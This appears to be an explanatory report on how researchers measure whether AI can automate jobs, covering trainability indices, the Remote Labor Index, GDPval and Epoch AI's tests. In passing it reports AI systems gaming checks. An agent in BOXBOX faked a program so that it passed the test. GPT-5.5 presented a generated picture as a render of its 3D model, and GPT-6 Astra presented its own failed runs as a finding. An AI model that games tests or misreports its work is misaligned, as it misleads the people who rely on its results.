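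Wei supports the rule by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so researchers would have little evidence about such tasks whether AI was good or bad at them. The better argument for the rule is that a model has far more to learn from when it can make millions of attempts and get an accurate score for each.

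A model needs chances to practice a task as well as results that can be checked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers verifiability the best predictor of what a network can learn. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that developers must be able to restart the environment and run many attempts efficiently. A surgeon's results, for instance, are fairly easy to check, but nobody can restart an operation on a real patient.

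### Work as a source of training data

Models also learn from records of ordinary work, such as tax returns that accountants have corrected. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell called a system that learns from the people it assists a "learning apprentice". *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model of this process, in which doing a task produces data, the data make machines better at the task, and the better machines take on more of it.

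In the model, the productivity of machines at task i is

ψᵢ = fᵢ × Dᵢ^η,

where Dᵢ is the data that past work on the task has produced. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional example helps less than the one before. The factor fᵢ differs between tasks, and one reason it may be high is that the task is easy to verify, so that each piece of work yields more usable data. If η is 0.5, a task with half the fᵢ of another needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity. Employers use machines for a task once that is cheaper than paying people.

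Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how easily the economy can replace the output of one task with that of another, measured in the model by σ. If σ is at most 1/η, people's share of tasks falls toward zero, because demand for the remaining tasks makes it worthwhile to use machines there too. If σ is higher, investment can keep going to the tasks that already have the most data, which then produce still more, and people may keep the other tasks permanently. But if data from one task help with similar tasks, and a chain of such links connects every task to every other, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the value of σ.

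Even in these cases, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. Farboodi and colleagues show that with a fixed amount of capital, people's share of tasks falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it might be 20% after ten years, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. People would keep these tasks because they were cheaper than machines, not because machines couldn't do them.

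The model helps explain why automation might be fast in some occupations and slow in others. It provides no evidence that every job is learnable, because it assumes that machines' productivity at every task rises without limit as data accumulate. It also assumes that a statistical measure of an AI model's errors translates directly into economic productivity, which Farboodi and colleagues themselves call a "substantial" assumption.

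### Tacit knowledge and Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people, such as walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, while some that are hard for people, such as playing Go, are easier for machines. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. One explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving movement and perception, so almost everyone is good at them and machines have a high standard to meet. Mathematics is much more recent, and people vary greatly in how well they do it.

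In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) uses this idea to estimate how automatable tasks are, regardless of what current AI can do. Three AI models score some 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors, and the index is the average of these scores. A task scores higher if people vary more in how well they perform it, if it has left more digital data, if it requires less tacit knowledge, and if the brain has less of a built-in advantage over neural networks. Tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, is the experience and intuition that workers have trouble putting into words.

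Management, science and engineering occupations score highest, and maintenance, farming and construction score lowest. Online merchants and logistics analysts are near the top, and riggers and power-line installers are near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tend to need more tacit knowledge, so this factor works in the opposite direction from the other three, which makes the overall average hard to interpret.

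Schaal treats tacit knowledge as an obstacle to automation, whereas Brynjolfsson and Mitchell valued machine learning because it does not require people to explain what they know. Both can be right, depending on what records exist for a task. Nobody can explain how they recognize a face, but systems learned to do it from millions of labeled photographs. An experienced tax preparer may sense that a client has forgotten to mention some income. A system could learn this too, but only if someone recorded the conversations and later found out which clients had forgotten something.

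Schaal hopes that the index will stay accurate longer than measures of current ability. This seems doubtful for data abundance, which changes whenever a firm starts recording its employees' work. Managers also score among the highest on Schaal's index, while the most senior managers score among the lowest on the RL Feasibility Index. A likely reason is that none of Schaal's four factors measures whether anyone can check the result, which is a serious omission if checking matters as much as Wei believes.

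### AI models as raters and graders

Both of these newer indices can be criticized as circular, as exposure scores can, because AI models do the rating. The RL index is somewhat less vulnerable because many of its questions are about the task, such as whether it produces a document that someone could inspect, and a rater can answer these without knowing much about AI. The close agreement between the three models also helps, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Schaal's raters, who had vaguer questions, agreed less, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81. Human raters are not obviously more reliable, as the funeral directors' score suggests.

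Better evidence would come from training systems on a random sample of tasks and comparing the results with the scores. Tomei and Klein Teeselink list a comparison with actual automation as a next step. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 files of instructions people had written for AI agents, and measured how closely the text resembled O*NET's task descriptions. The occupations that the files matched best corresponded more closely to measures of technical capability, including the RL index, than to records of conversations with AI. However, people had built fewer agents for the best-paid and most educated occupations, and Lee and colleagues conclude that feasibility is necessary but not sufficient for adoption. The files show what people tried to delegate, but not whether the agents succeeded.

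Another worry is that training will improve a model's scores without giving it the judgment a job needs. In an example from *BOXBOX* (2026), an AI agent had to speed up a program that scans source code and reports statistics about it. The agent replaced the program with one that returned the correct statistics for the code the agent expected, without scanning anything. The replacement passed the test available to the agent and failed only when the graders used different code. Graders can also miss faults they do not know to look for. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes this argument about shoppers, who buy products with flaws they never notice. Similarly, a tax return may match every document the client supplied but omit a deduction that a good preparer would have asked about.

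Developers can reply that a better test fixes this. TaxLab already tests whether models ask for missing facts. But good tests are hard to make. *BOXBOX* checked its tasks against six kinds of cheating and accepted only 100 of 239 candidates. Those tasks had measurable results, and the objection still applies to judgment that nobody knows how to measure.

Other researchers think the emphasis on checkable answers makes training look more limited than it is. Developers can break subjective work into a rubric, a list of specific points for a grader to check. An AI grader might be unable to judge whether a letter of tax advice is good, but it could check whether the letter states its assumptions, uses the correct thresholds and mentions the deadline. Companies already sell such material. Appen's *Support RL Tasks & Verifiers* offers 500 customer-support tasks, such as deciding on refunds, with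 fixed answers and optional rubrics. The instructions for the RL Feasibility Index also tell raters to take progress in rubrics into account, so its scores for subjective work already depend on a forecast.

Results from robotics suggest that rubrics help but that the grader still matters. *FLORA* (2026) compared ten general-purpose models with a specialized one at grading robots' work. GPT-6 Astra had the smallest error of all when it scored against a rubric. On a separate test of detecting failures, it caught none, and the other general-purpose models caught at most 12%. The specialized grader caught 53%. Most of these graders would therefore usually miss a robot's failures during training.

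### Robots, dates and costs

The RL index gives physical tasks a zero because it covers only training in software, so a roofer's score does not show whether a robot could learn to lay shingles. *FLORA* itself describes tools for producing robots' training data, and Farboodi and colleagues mention systems that learn surgical tasks from video. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell blamed the difficulty of physical tasks more on clumsy machinery than on learning. The zeros also lower the scores of occupations that mix physical and desk work, so a microbiologist's low score does not show that the desk work is hard to learn.

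"Feasible to train" also leaves out cost. A training environment costs about the same to build whether people do the task a thousand times a year or a million times. If one cost $1 million and saved $20 per tax return, it would pay for itself after 50,000 returns, not counting the cost of running the model. A large chain could reach that in a season, but a specialist who handles a few hundred unusual estates a year never would. Automation also saves less when workers are paid less, and some of the highest-scoring occupations are among the lower-paid.

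AI systems can practice at little cost where mistakes have no consequences. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an earlier system that produced checked examples of tasks on live websites for about $1 each. But the system could not log in, complete purchases or send messages, so the examples did not include those steps. The developers had to build imitation websites to produce examples that did. An AI tax system could likewise practice on invented clients at little cost, but it could not file thousands of trial returns with the IRS.

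The RL index does not give a date either. Its five-year horizon applies to the training methods that raters may assume, and does not predict that anyone will use them by then. A tax preparer's score would be 70.85 whether or not anyone had built the necessary environments.

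## The view that only completed work is evidence

An occupation can score high on exposure or trainability before any AI system has done the work. Some researchers therefore trust only finished work. They give AI systems whole projects like those that clients or employers pay people to do, and count a project as automated only if the result meets a professional standard. Of the four senses of "can", they accept only demonstrated ability as evidence and treat the other three as predictions.

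The main argument for this standard is that clients pay only for finished projects. Sehwag, a researcher who helped build one of the tests, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that an AI system might design a beautiful window, but nobody will pay for it if its dimensions are wrong. According to Sehwag, AI agents can complete parts of many projects but mostly cannot complete whole ones reliably.

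Scores that add up separate tasks can hide this problem. Suppose a project has five steps and an AI system can do four of them. A score based on the share of steps would be 80%, but the client has nothing to use until someone does the fifth, and that person may first have to understand and correct the other four. A test of the whole project accounts for this. It also doesn't require anyone to imagine software that nobody has built, which the exposure raters had to do.

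Freelance work suits such tests because each project comes with written instructions, a price and an example of acceptable work. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, chose it to get "the clearest possible view" of what AI agents can do on their own. The tests are expensive because professionals have to supply the projects and other people have to judge the results. A test may therefore cover only a few hundred projects.

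### The Remote Labor Index

Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of these 550 projects and added some from other sources, for a total of 240. The professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. The median price was $200, though a few projects cost over $10,000.

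Most of the projects involve pictures, sound or three-dimensional models. In one, the freelancer spent 60 hours modeling a set of earbuds and animating five of their features. In another, it took 30 hours to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which at least two of them consider the AI's work acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

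In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. The judges called 45.6% of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and often found several faults in the same submission. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

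By value, the agents did even worse. Manus's six projects had earned their human authors $1,720, which is 1.2% of the $143,991 that clients paid for all 240. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects. If Hᵢ is the professional's price for project i, and Aᵢ is the cost of the cheapest AI system that completes it, then

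autoflation = 1 − Σ min(Hᵢ, Aᵢ) / Σ Hᵢ.

When no AI system completes a project, Aᵢ is infinite, so the formula keeps the professional's price. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI system completes only the $200 project, for $20. The total falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18% even though the automation rate is 33%. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects to give to AI. That would be hard to know in practice.

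Nearly every project failed, so the automation rate could barely distinguish one agent from another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to finishing a project, and converted the answers into Elo scores like those used in chess. On a scale that puts the professionals at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, which implies that judges would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, a sign of progress even though almost all the work was unacceptable.

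The automation rate soon began to rise. The table combines the launch results with those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
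| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's July result as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5.2's rate, which Anthropic measured at high effort, corresponds to about 99 of 240 projects.

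### Better models and better setups

The July results came from a different setup as well as newer models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspect that the first round underestimated what the models could do. Each agent had one hour for work that had taken a professional 29 hours on average, and a computer with little of the relevant software. Some agents used Linux, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they worked with less capable substitutes. Other agents worked through typed commands and relied on separate image and video generators, whose faults appeared in the finished work.

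The scaffold may have mattered too. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

For the July round, the testers ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the coding tools these companies sell to developers. They also gave the models a way to operate ordinary programs on a screen. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. It could spend up to $50 on a project, or $150 if the model was Fable 5, which costs more per token.

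The testers also added a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. According to the Center for AI Safety, this improves the results and makes extra spending more useful.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from these changes. Some evidence suggests that a better setup alone was not enough. Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only about 4% of the projects. In the July round, the three models' scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, although their resources were similar except for Fable 5's larger budget. Differences between the models probably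 account for much of that gap. Running the 2025 models in the 2026 setup would help separate the two effects.

The distinction between a model and its software matters to anyone who wants to know what training has achieved, though an employer buying the two together may not care. If an old model can complete a project when given a critic and more time, that ability could have been elicited from the start.

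The budgets also affect whether the work would be worth automating. If a firm spent the full $150 on every project and Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them, each acceptable project would cost about $950, before the cost of checking. The average project in the index cost about $600 when a person did it. Most attempts did not reach the spending limit, so the real figure would be lower, but the estimate shows why a system that can do some of the work may not be cheaper than a freelancer. At a 41.3% success rate and the same $150 per attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $360.

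### Human judges and AI judges

This kind of test depends on reliable judges. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time about whether to accept an AI's work, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. The comparisons between agents are better evidence of reliability. Judges could choose either agent or call a tie, and they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases. The researchers also rechecked every AI submission that the judges had marked as a success.

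The judges took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a piece of work. That is long enough to notice a missing file or a clumsy drawing, but perhaps not a wrong measurement deep in a building plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less often as the AI's work becomes more complex. They suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge as a cheaper alternative to human judges. It inspects the AI's and the professional's work in the appropriate programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The testers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%, then gave it work from two newer models.

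| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3 times |

For GPT-5.5, the AI judge accepted about 43 projects and the human judges accepted 15. Even if the AI judge accepted all 15 of those, at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong by the human standard.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would see the problem, but the AI judge, like the agents it was judging, was poor at operating 3D software. Matching the acceptance rate on older models could not correct this, because newer models were better at producing work that looks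 finished.

The AI judge did put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but it would not show an employer how much of the work either version would complete.

### Why GDPval scores were so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval gives a very different impression from the Remote Labor Index, which came out a month later. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote from a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional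 about seven hours on average.

Experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. They choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. At that time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%.

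The difference seems to come mainly from the kind of work. GDPval mostly tests research and writing, usually delivered as documents, spreadsheets or slides. Language models are much better at this work than at animation or 3D design. The same pattern appears within the Remote Labor Index, where reports and code for charts were among the few things the first agents did well.

The length of the projects probably matters less. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on the projects that took people longest, though Brand and Burnham had earlier mentioned length as one explanation. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a test with 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that each take experts about two hours. The top score in February 2026 was 30%. The test's designers made the tasks hard for models and surrounded the relevant files with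 irrelevant ones.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also score work differently. A GDPval expert picks the better of two pieces of work, so the result does not show whether either is good enough to use. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work has to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a client. AI can also match a human's work more easily when a task, such as writing a routine email, leaves little room for excellence.

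"Parity with experts" can therefore mislead. A model that wins or ties 74% of the time does worse than the professional on about one task in four, and the score does not show how much worse. A firm may be happy to use the model if the worse work is slightly dull reports, but if it is price quotes with the wrong prices, someone has to check every quote.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Researchers at Epoch AI tried a more direct approach and tested whether AI could do their own jobs. Anson Ho made the first attempt in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), which came out in February. He argued that standard benchmarks favor tidy tasks with clear answers because those are easy to score, and chose three tasks that he expected to be difficult:

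- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from data that Ho supplied. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, and still thought it would be easier to start again from scratch.
- Two agents had to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied it successfully but made up the footnotes.

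Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, about as much effort as he would put into ordinary work, so someone else might have got better results from the same models. He gave AI an even chance of rebuilding the website by late 2027, copying the article by mid-2028, and writing an article to his liking by around the end of 2028.

A larger test followed in October, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would receive, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

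In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. For instance, when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it had many examples to follow but included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

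In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In a data center analysis, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with AI judges.

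Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so the 17-point gap supports the case for testing real work. An employer who relied on the index would have thought the choice between them hardly mattered.

### Why 65% of the requirements is not 65% of a job

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do about two-thirds of the work. One is that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research topics but had more trouble designing an experiment that someone could run.

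One mistake can also invalidate otherwise good work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, so the report's main conclusion was wrong, even if the report met most of its other requirements.

Small shortfalls on individual requirements also compound. If a model had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten independent requirements, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. With an 82% chance, it would do so about 14% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but results on AA-Briefcase, a test built from thousands of scattered emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, show a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge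 work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of the tasks.

The time saved may also be much less than 65%. Someone has to find the mistakes before correcting them, and wrong work may look as polished as correct work. Ho's decision to rewrite his article shows that the saving can be zero.

This helps explain how AI can improve for a long time without much effect on a particular job, and then take over one of its tasks quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues originally included a task to make a basic chart, but removed it because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing the task was reasonable, since it no longer distinguished the best models from one another, but the finding that "no model met the standard on any task" therefore describes only the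 tasks that remained. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters, models could keep failing every task in the test while doing more and more of Epoch's work.

### Tests of smaller pieces of work

AI does much better when the pieces of work are smaller and the standard is lower. Researchers at MIT tested 41 models on more than 11,000 text tasks based on O*NET and had people experienced in the work rate the results. By late 2025, models produced minimally acceptable work about 65% of the time, up from roughly half in spring 2024. The tasks involve no 3D models or video, and "minimally acceptable" is a lower standard than matching a professional. These results are compatible with the much lower scores on the Remote Labor Index, because a model that can write most of the documents an occupation requires may be unable to finish a project that combines them with other work.

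Upwork tested AI agents on 322 jobs that real clients had posted and paid for. It chose fairly simple, well-defined jobs and had freelancers break each one down into requirements they could check. Agents working alone often failed, but did better after an expert told them what was wrong. The study is a good test of AI as an assistant but weaker evidence of automation, because the expert's feedback is also work that somebody has to pay for.

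In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users.

Researchers had given these tasks to the agents, which makes the tasks realistic but complicates the comparison. Researchers presumably keep some tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail, so the agents might complete a smaller share of all the company's research tasks. The tasks may also have become harder since March, since people are likely to trust agents with harder work as the agents improve. In that case, the doubling understates the improvement.

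### Limits of the tests

A test can include only work that someone can package and judge, so it leaves out some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index started with Upwork's 64 categories of work, of which 43 were considered suitable, and projects from only 23 passed the later checks. The index leaves out search engine optimization because the results take time to appear, and back-end programming because judges could not easily inspect it on a web page. It also excludes tutoring, which requires contact with a client, and project management, which requires a team. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI system could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at this other work.

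Task selection can also make AI look worse than it is. The index contains a lot of animation and design because judges can assess them by looking, but language models are weak in these areas and strong in back-end programming. APEX-Agents uses tasks that were deliberately made harder, and Ho chose tasks that he expected to expose weaknesses. None of these scores is therefore a good estimate of the share of all computer work that AI can do.

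Most of the tests also give the system everything it needs at the start. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's brief and files must contain all the information needed to finish the project. Real clients often change their minds, forget to mention things or discover what they want only when they see a first version. Brand and Burnham think a complete brief is more realistic for freelancing than for office work, where an employee has to find relevant information among many files and follow company policies that the instructions don't mention. They conclude that even a perfect score would mostly mean that people delegate and check more of their work, not that their jobs would disappear.

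In Epoch's test and DAPLab's tax test, the system has to find some of the information itself. But a misunderstanding can't develop over months in either test, the way it might with a real client or employer.

Negative results also go out of date quickly. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, Scale AI wrote that the data did not support fears of "imminent, widespread automation". That was a fair description of agents that completed 2.5% of the projects, but thirteen months later a model completed 41.3%. HCAMag was still reporting a top score of 4.17% in mid-2026, around the time that Fable 5 scored nearly four times that.

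The details of the failures have changed too. One project in the index is to change the cut of the stone in an engagement ring. Scale AI describes an early agent that ignored the client's picture and generated two new rings that did not match each other. By July 2026, Fable 5 could produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring the client had requested. The judges still found the work unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A list of what AI agents cannot do, compiled from the failures of 2025, would have missed this change.

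### What a failure shows about trainable ability

A single failed project is weak evidence that AI can't be trained to do the work, because a better setup or more training might lead to success. Someone who accepts only completed work as evidence should say that the ability is unproven, not that AI lacks it or can't acquire it.

A success is much more informative, because it shows that developers can train a system to complete that project to a professional standard. Memorization probably doesn't explain the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the testers keep 230 of the 240 projects private and the project descriptions don't appear in web searches. Developers may have trained their models on similar freelance work, but a success would still show that models can be trained to do such work. Developers have thus managed to train systems to do well over a third of the projects,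 although in October 2025 the best agent had completed only six.

This does not show that models can be trained to complete the remaining projects too. They presumably learned the easiest ones first, and the rest may require skills that are much harder to teach. It would be careless to assume either that the trend will continue to 100% or that the 2.5% is permanent.

The reason a submission failed is more informative than the fact that it failed. In the first round, 17.6% of submissions included corrupted or empty files. A program can detect these, so developers can easily penalize them in training, and there was little reason to expect the problem to last. Poor quality, the most common fault, is more serious. People can recognize an amateurish design, but training requires many such judgments, and an AI judge that accepts GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture would train a model to produce more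 fakes.

Repeated failure despite serious attempts at training would be stronger evidence. The tests of completed work rarely provide it, because they don't record how hard anyone tried to train the system.

For example, the Center for AI Safety lists music transcription among the tasks that models could not yet do in mid-2026, although a skilled professional can do it quickly. But software can turn any written score into audio, so developers could generate millions of recordings with known correct transcriptions. Real recordings would be harder because of noise and overlapping instruments, but transcription looks more like a task that developers have neglected than one that AI cannot learn.

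## The view that doing the tasks is not doing the job

Developers may eventually have a system for each of the tax preparer's twelve tasks, and each system may pass a fair test of its task. Many economists would still hesitate to say AI could do the job, because the tasks in most jobs depend on one another. A preparer who misunderstands a client's answers will compute the wrong tax even if her arithmetic is perfect.

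The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that doing a job's tasks is not the same as doing the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes their description of most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas contrasts this view with the usual exposure score, which adds up a job's tasks as if automating one had no effect on the others. Tests of whole projects capture some of the dependence between tasks, but not the connections between a job's projects.

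### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job consists of 20 linked tasks and a system does each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of doing all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system that does well on single tasks would therefore make at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of its attempts at the whole job. To complete the whole job without a mistake 95% of the time, it would have to do each task correctly about 99.7% of the time.

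Errors are independent if a mistake in one task doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. That may be roughly true of random slips, such as a misread digit, but some cases are harder than others in every task. Suppose 80% of clients keep tidy records, and the system does each task right 99% of the time for them but only 79% of the time for everyone else. Its average accuracy per task is still 95%, but it now gets 66% of cases entirely right, because the mistakes cluster in the difficult ones.

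One mistake can also cause others. If the system misreads a client's income, the tax, the refund and the advice about next year will all be wrong. As long as the system succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier tasks have gone right, these later errors do not lower the 36%, because a single error already spoils the case. They do make the case more work to repair.

Checking can greatly improve these figures. The table shows the chance that all 20 tasks in a run end up correct when errors are independent and a checker looks at every task and corrects some share of the mistakes.

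| Success per task | No checking | Checker corrects half | Checker corrects nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

A checker catches more mistakes when they are visible in the finished work. Software can find a blank field or a column that does not add up, but a checker would have to interview the client again to find a deduction that nobody asked about. A second copy of the same model may also be a poor checker, since it is likely to overlook whatever the first copy overlooked.

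A firm could also check only the finished work. If a reviewer rejects 80% of the faulty cases and the system starts each rejected case over, about 74% of the cases that pass will be flawless, and the system will need about two attempts for each. Checking every task, and catching 80% of the errors, would raise that share to 82% but require 20 checks per case. Starting over also does little for a client whose records the system has already failed to handle once.

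The main cost of checking AI's work is people's time. If each task takes a person an hour and checking it takes 15 minutes, a firm that has people check everything still pays for a quarter of the original labor. The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a theory in which the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it in an unbroken block. Two workplaces where AI can do ten of 20 tasks would have the same exposure score, even if the tasks were in a different order. If the ten tasks come in a row, a person hands the case over and takes it back once. If they alternate with human tasks, this happens ten times, and each time there is something to explain or check.

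The same arithmetic applies to people. A preparer who does each of 20 tasks right 99% of the time makes a mistake in almost one case in five before checking her work. But she also notices when a refund looks odd and finds out why. The 36% figure is therefore a serious objection to a system that never revisits its work, but a weaker one if the system can find and correct its own mistakes.

### The O-ring model

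The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory of production after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In his model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the product however well people do the others, and improving one task makes the others more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reproduces a 2015 passage in which David Autor applied this to automation. He argued that when a machine makes some steps more reliable or cheaper, it "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

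Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb turned the idea into a model of AI. In the model of Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, a worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. With the time divided evenly, output is

(ah/n)ⁿ.

If a firm gives k of the tasks to machines that do them with quality θ, the worker divides the same hours among fewer tasks, and output becomes

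θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among ten tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Suppose also that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task, and that output is the product of the ten qualities. If a machine takes over one task and matches the worker's old quality, she can spend 11% longer on each of the other nine. Those nine improvements multiply together to make output 2.6 times as high. Even if the machine did its task only 39% as well as she did, output would not fall. If machines take over nine tasks and match her old quality, she has all 40 hours for the last one, and output rises tenfold.

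These numbers are too high because the model assumes that spending twice as long on a task always makes the result twice as good. Tax advice doesn't become ten times better when the preparer spends a week on it instead of half a day. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating nine tasks would raise output about threefold. But the basic mechanism, which Gans and Goldfarb call "focus", seems sound. When routine tasks are automated, people can spend more time on the tasks that limit the quality of the result, such as a manager's difficult negotiation.

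Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. They also expect firms to adopt AI in jumps, because automating one task changes what a firm gains from automating the next. A firm might change nothing for years while AI improves smoothly, then automate several tasks at once.

### What happens to the last 10%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point at a press briefing in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He thought this would make each worker about ten times as productive.

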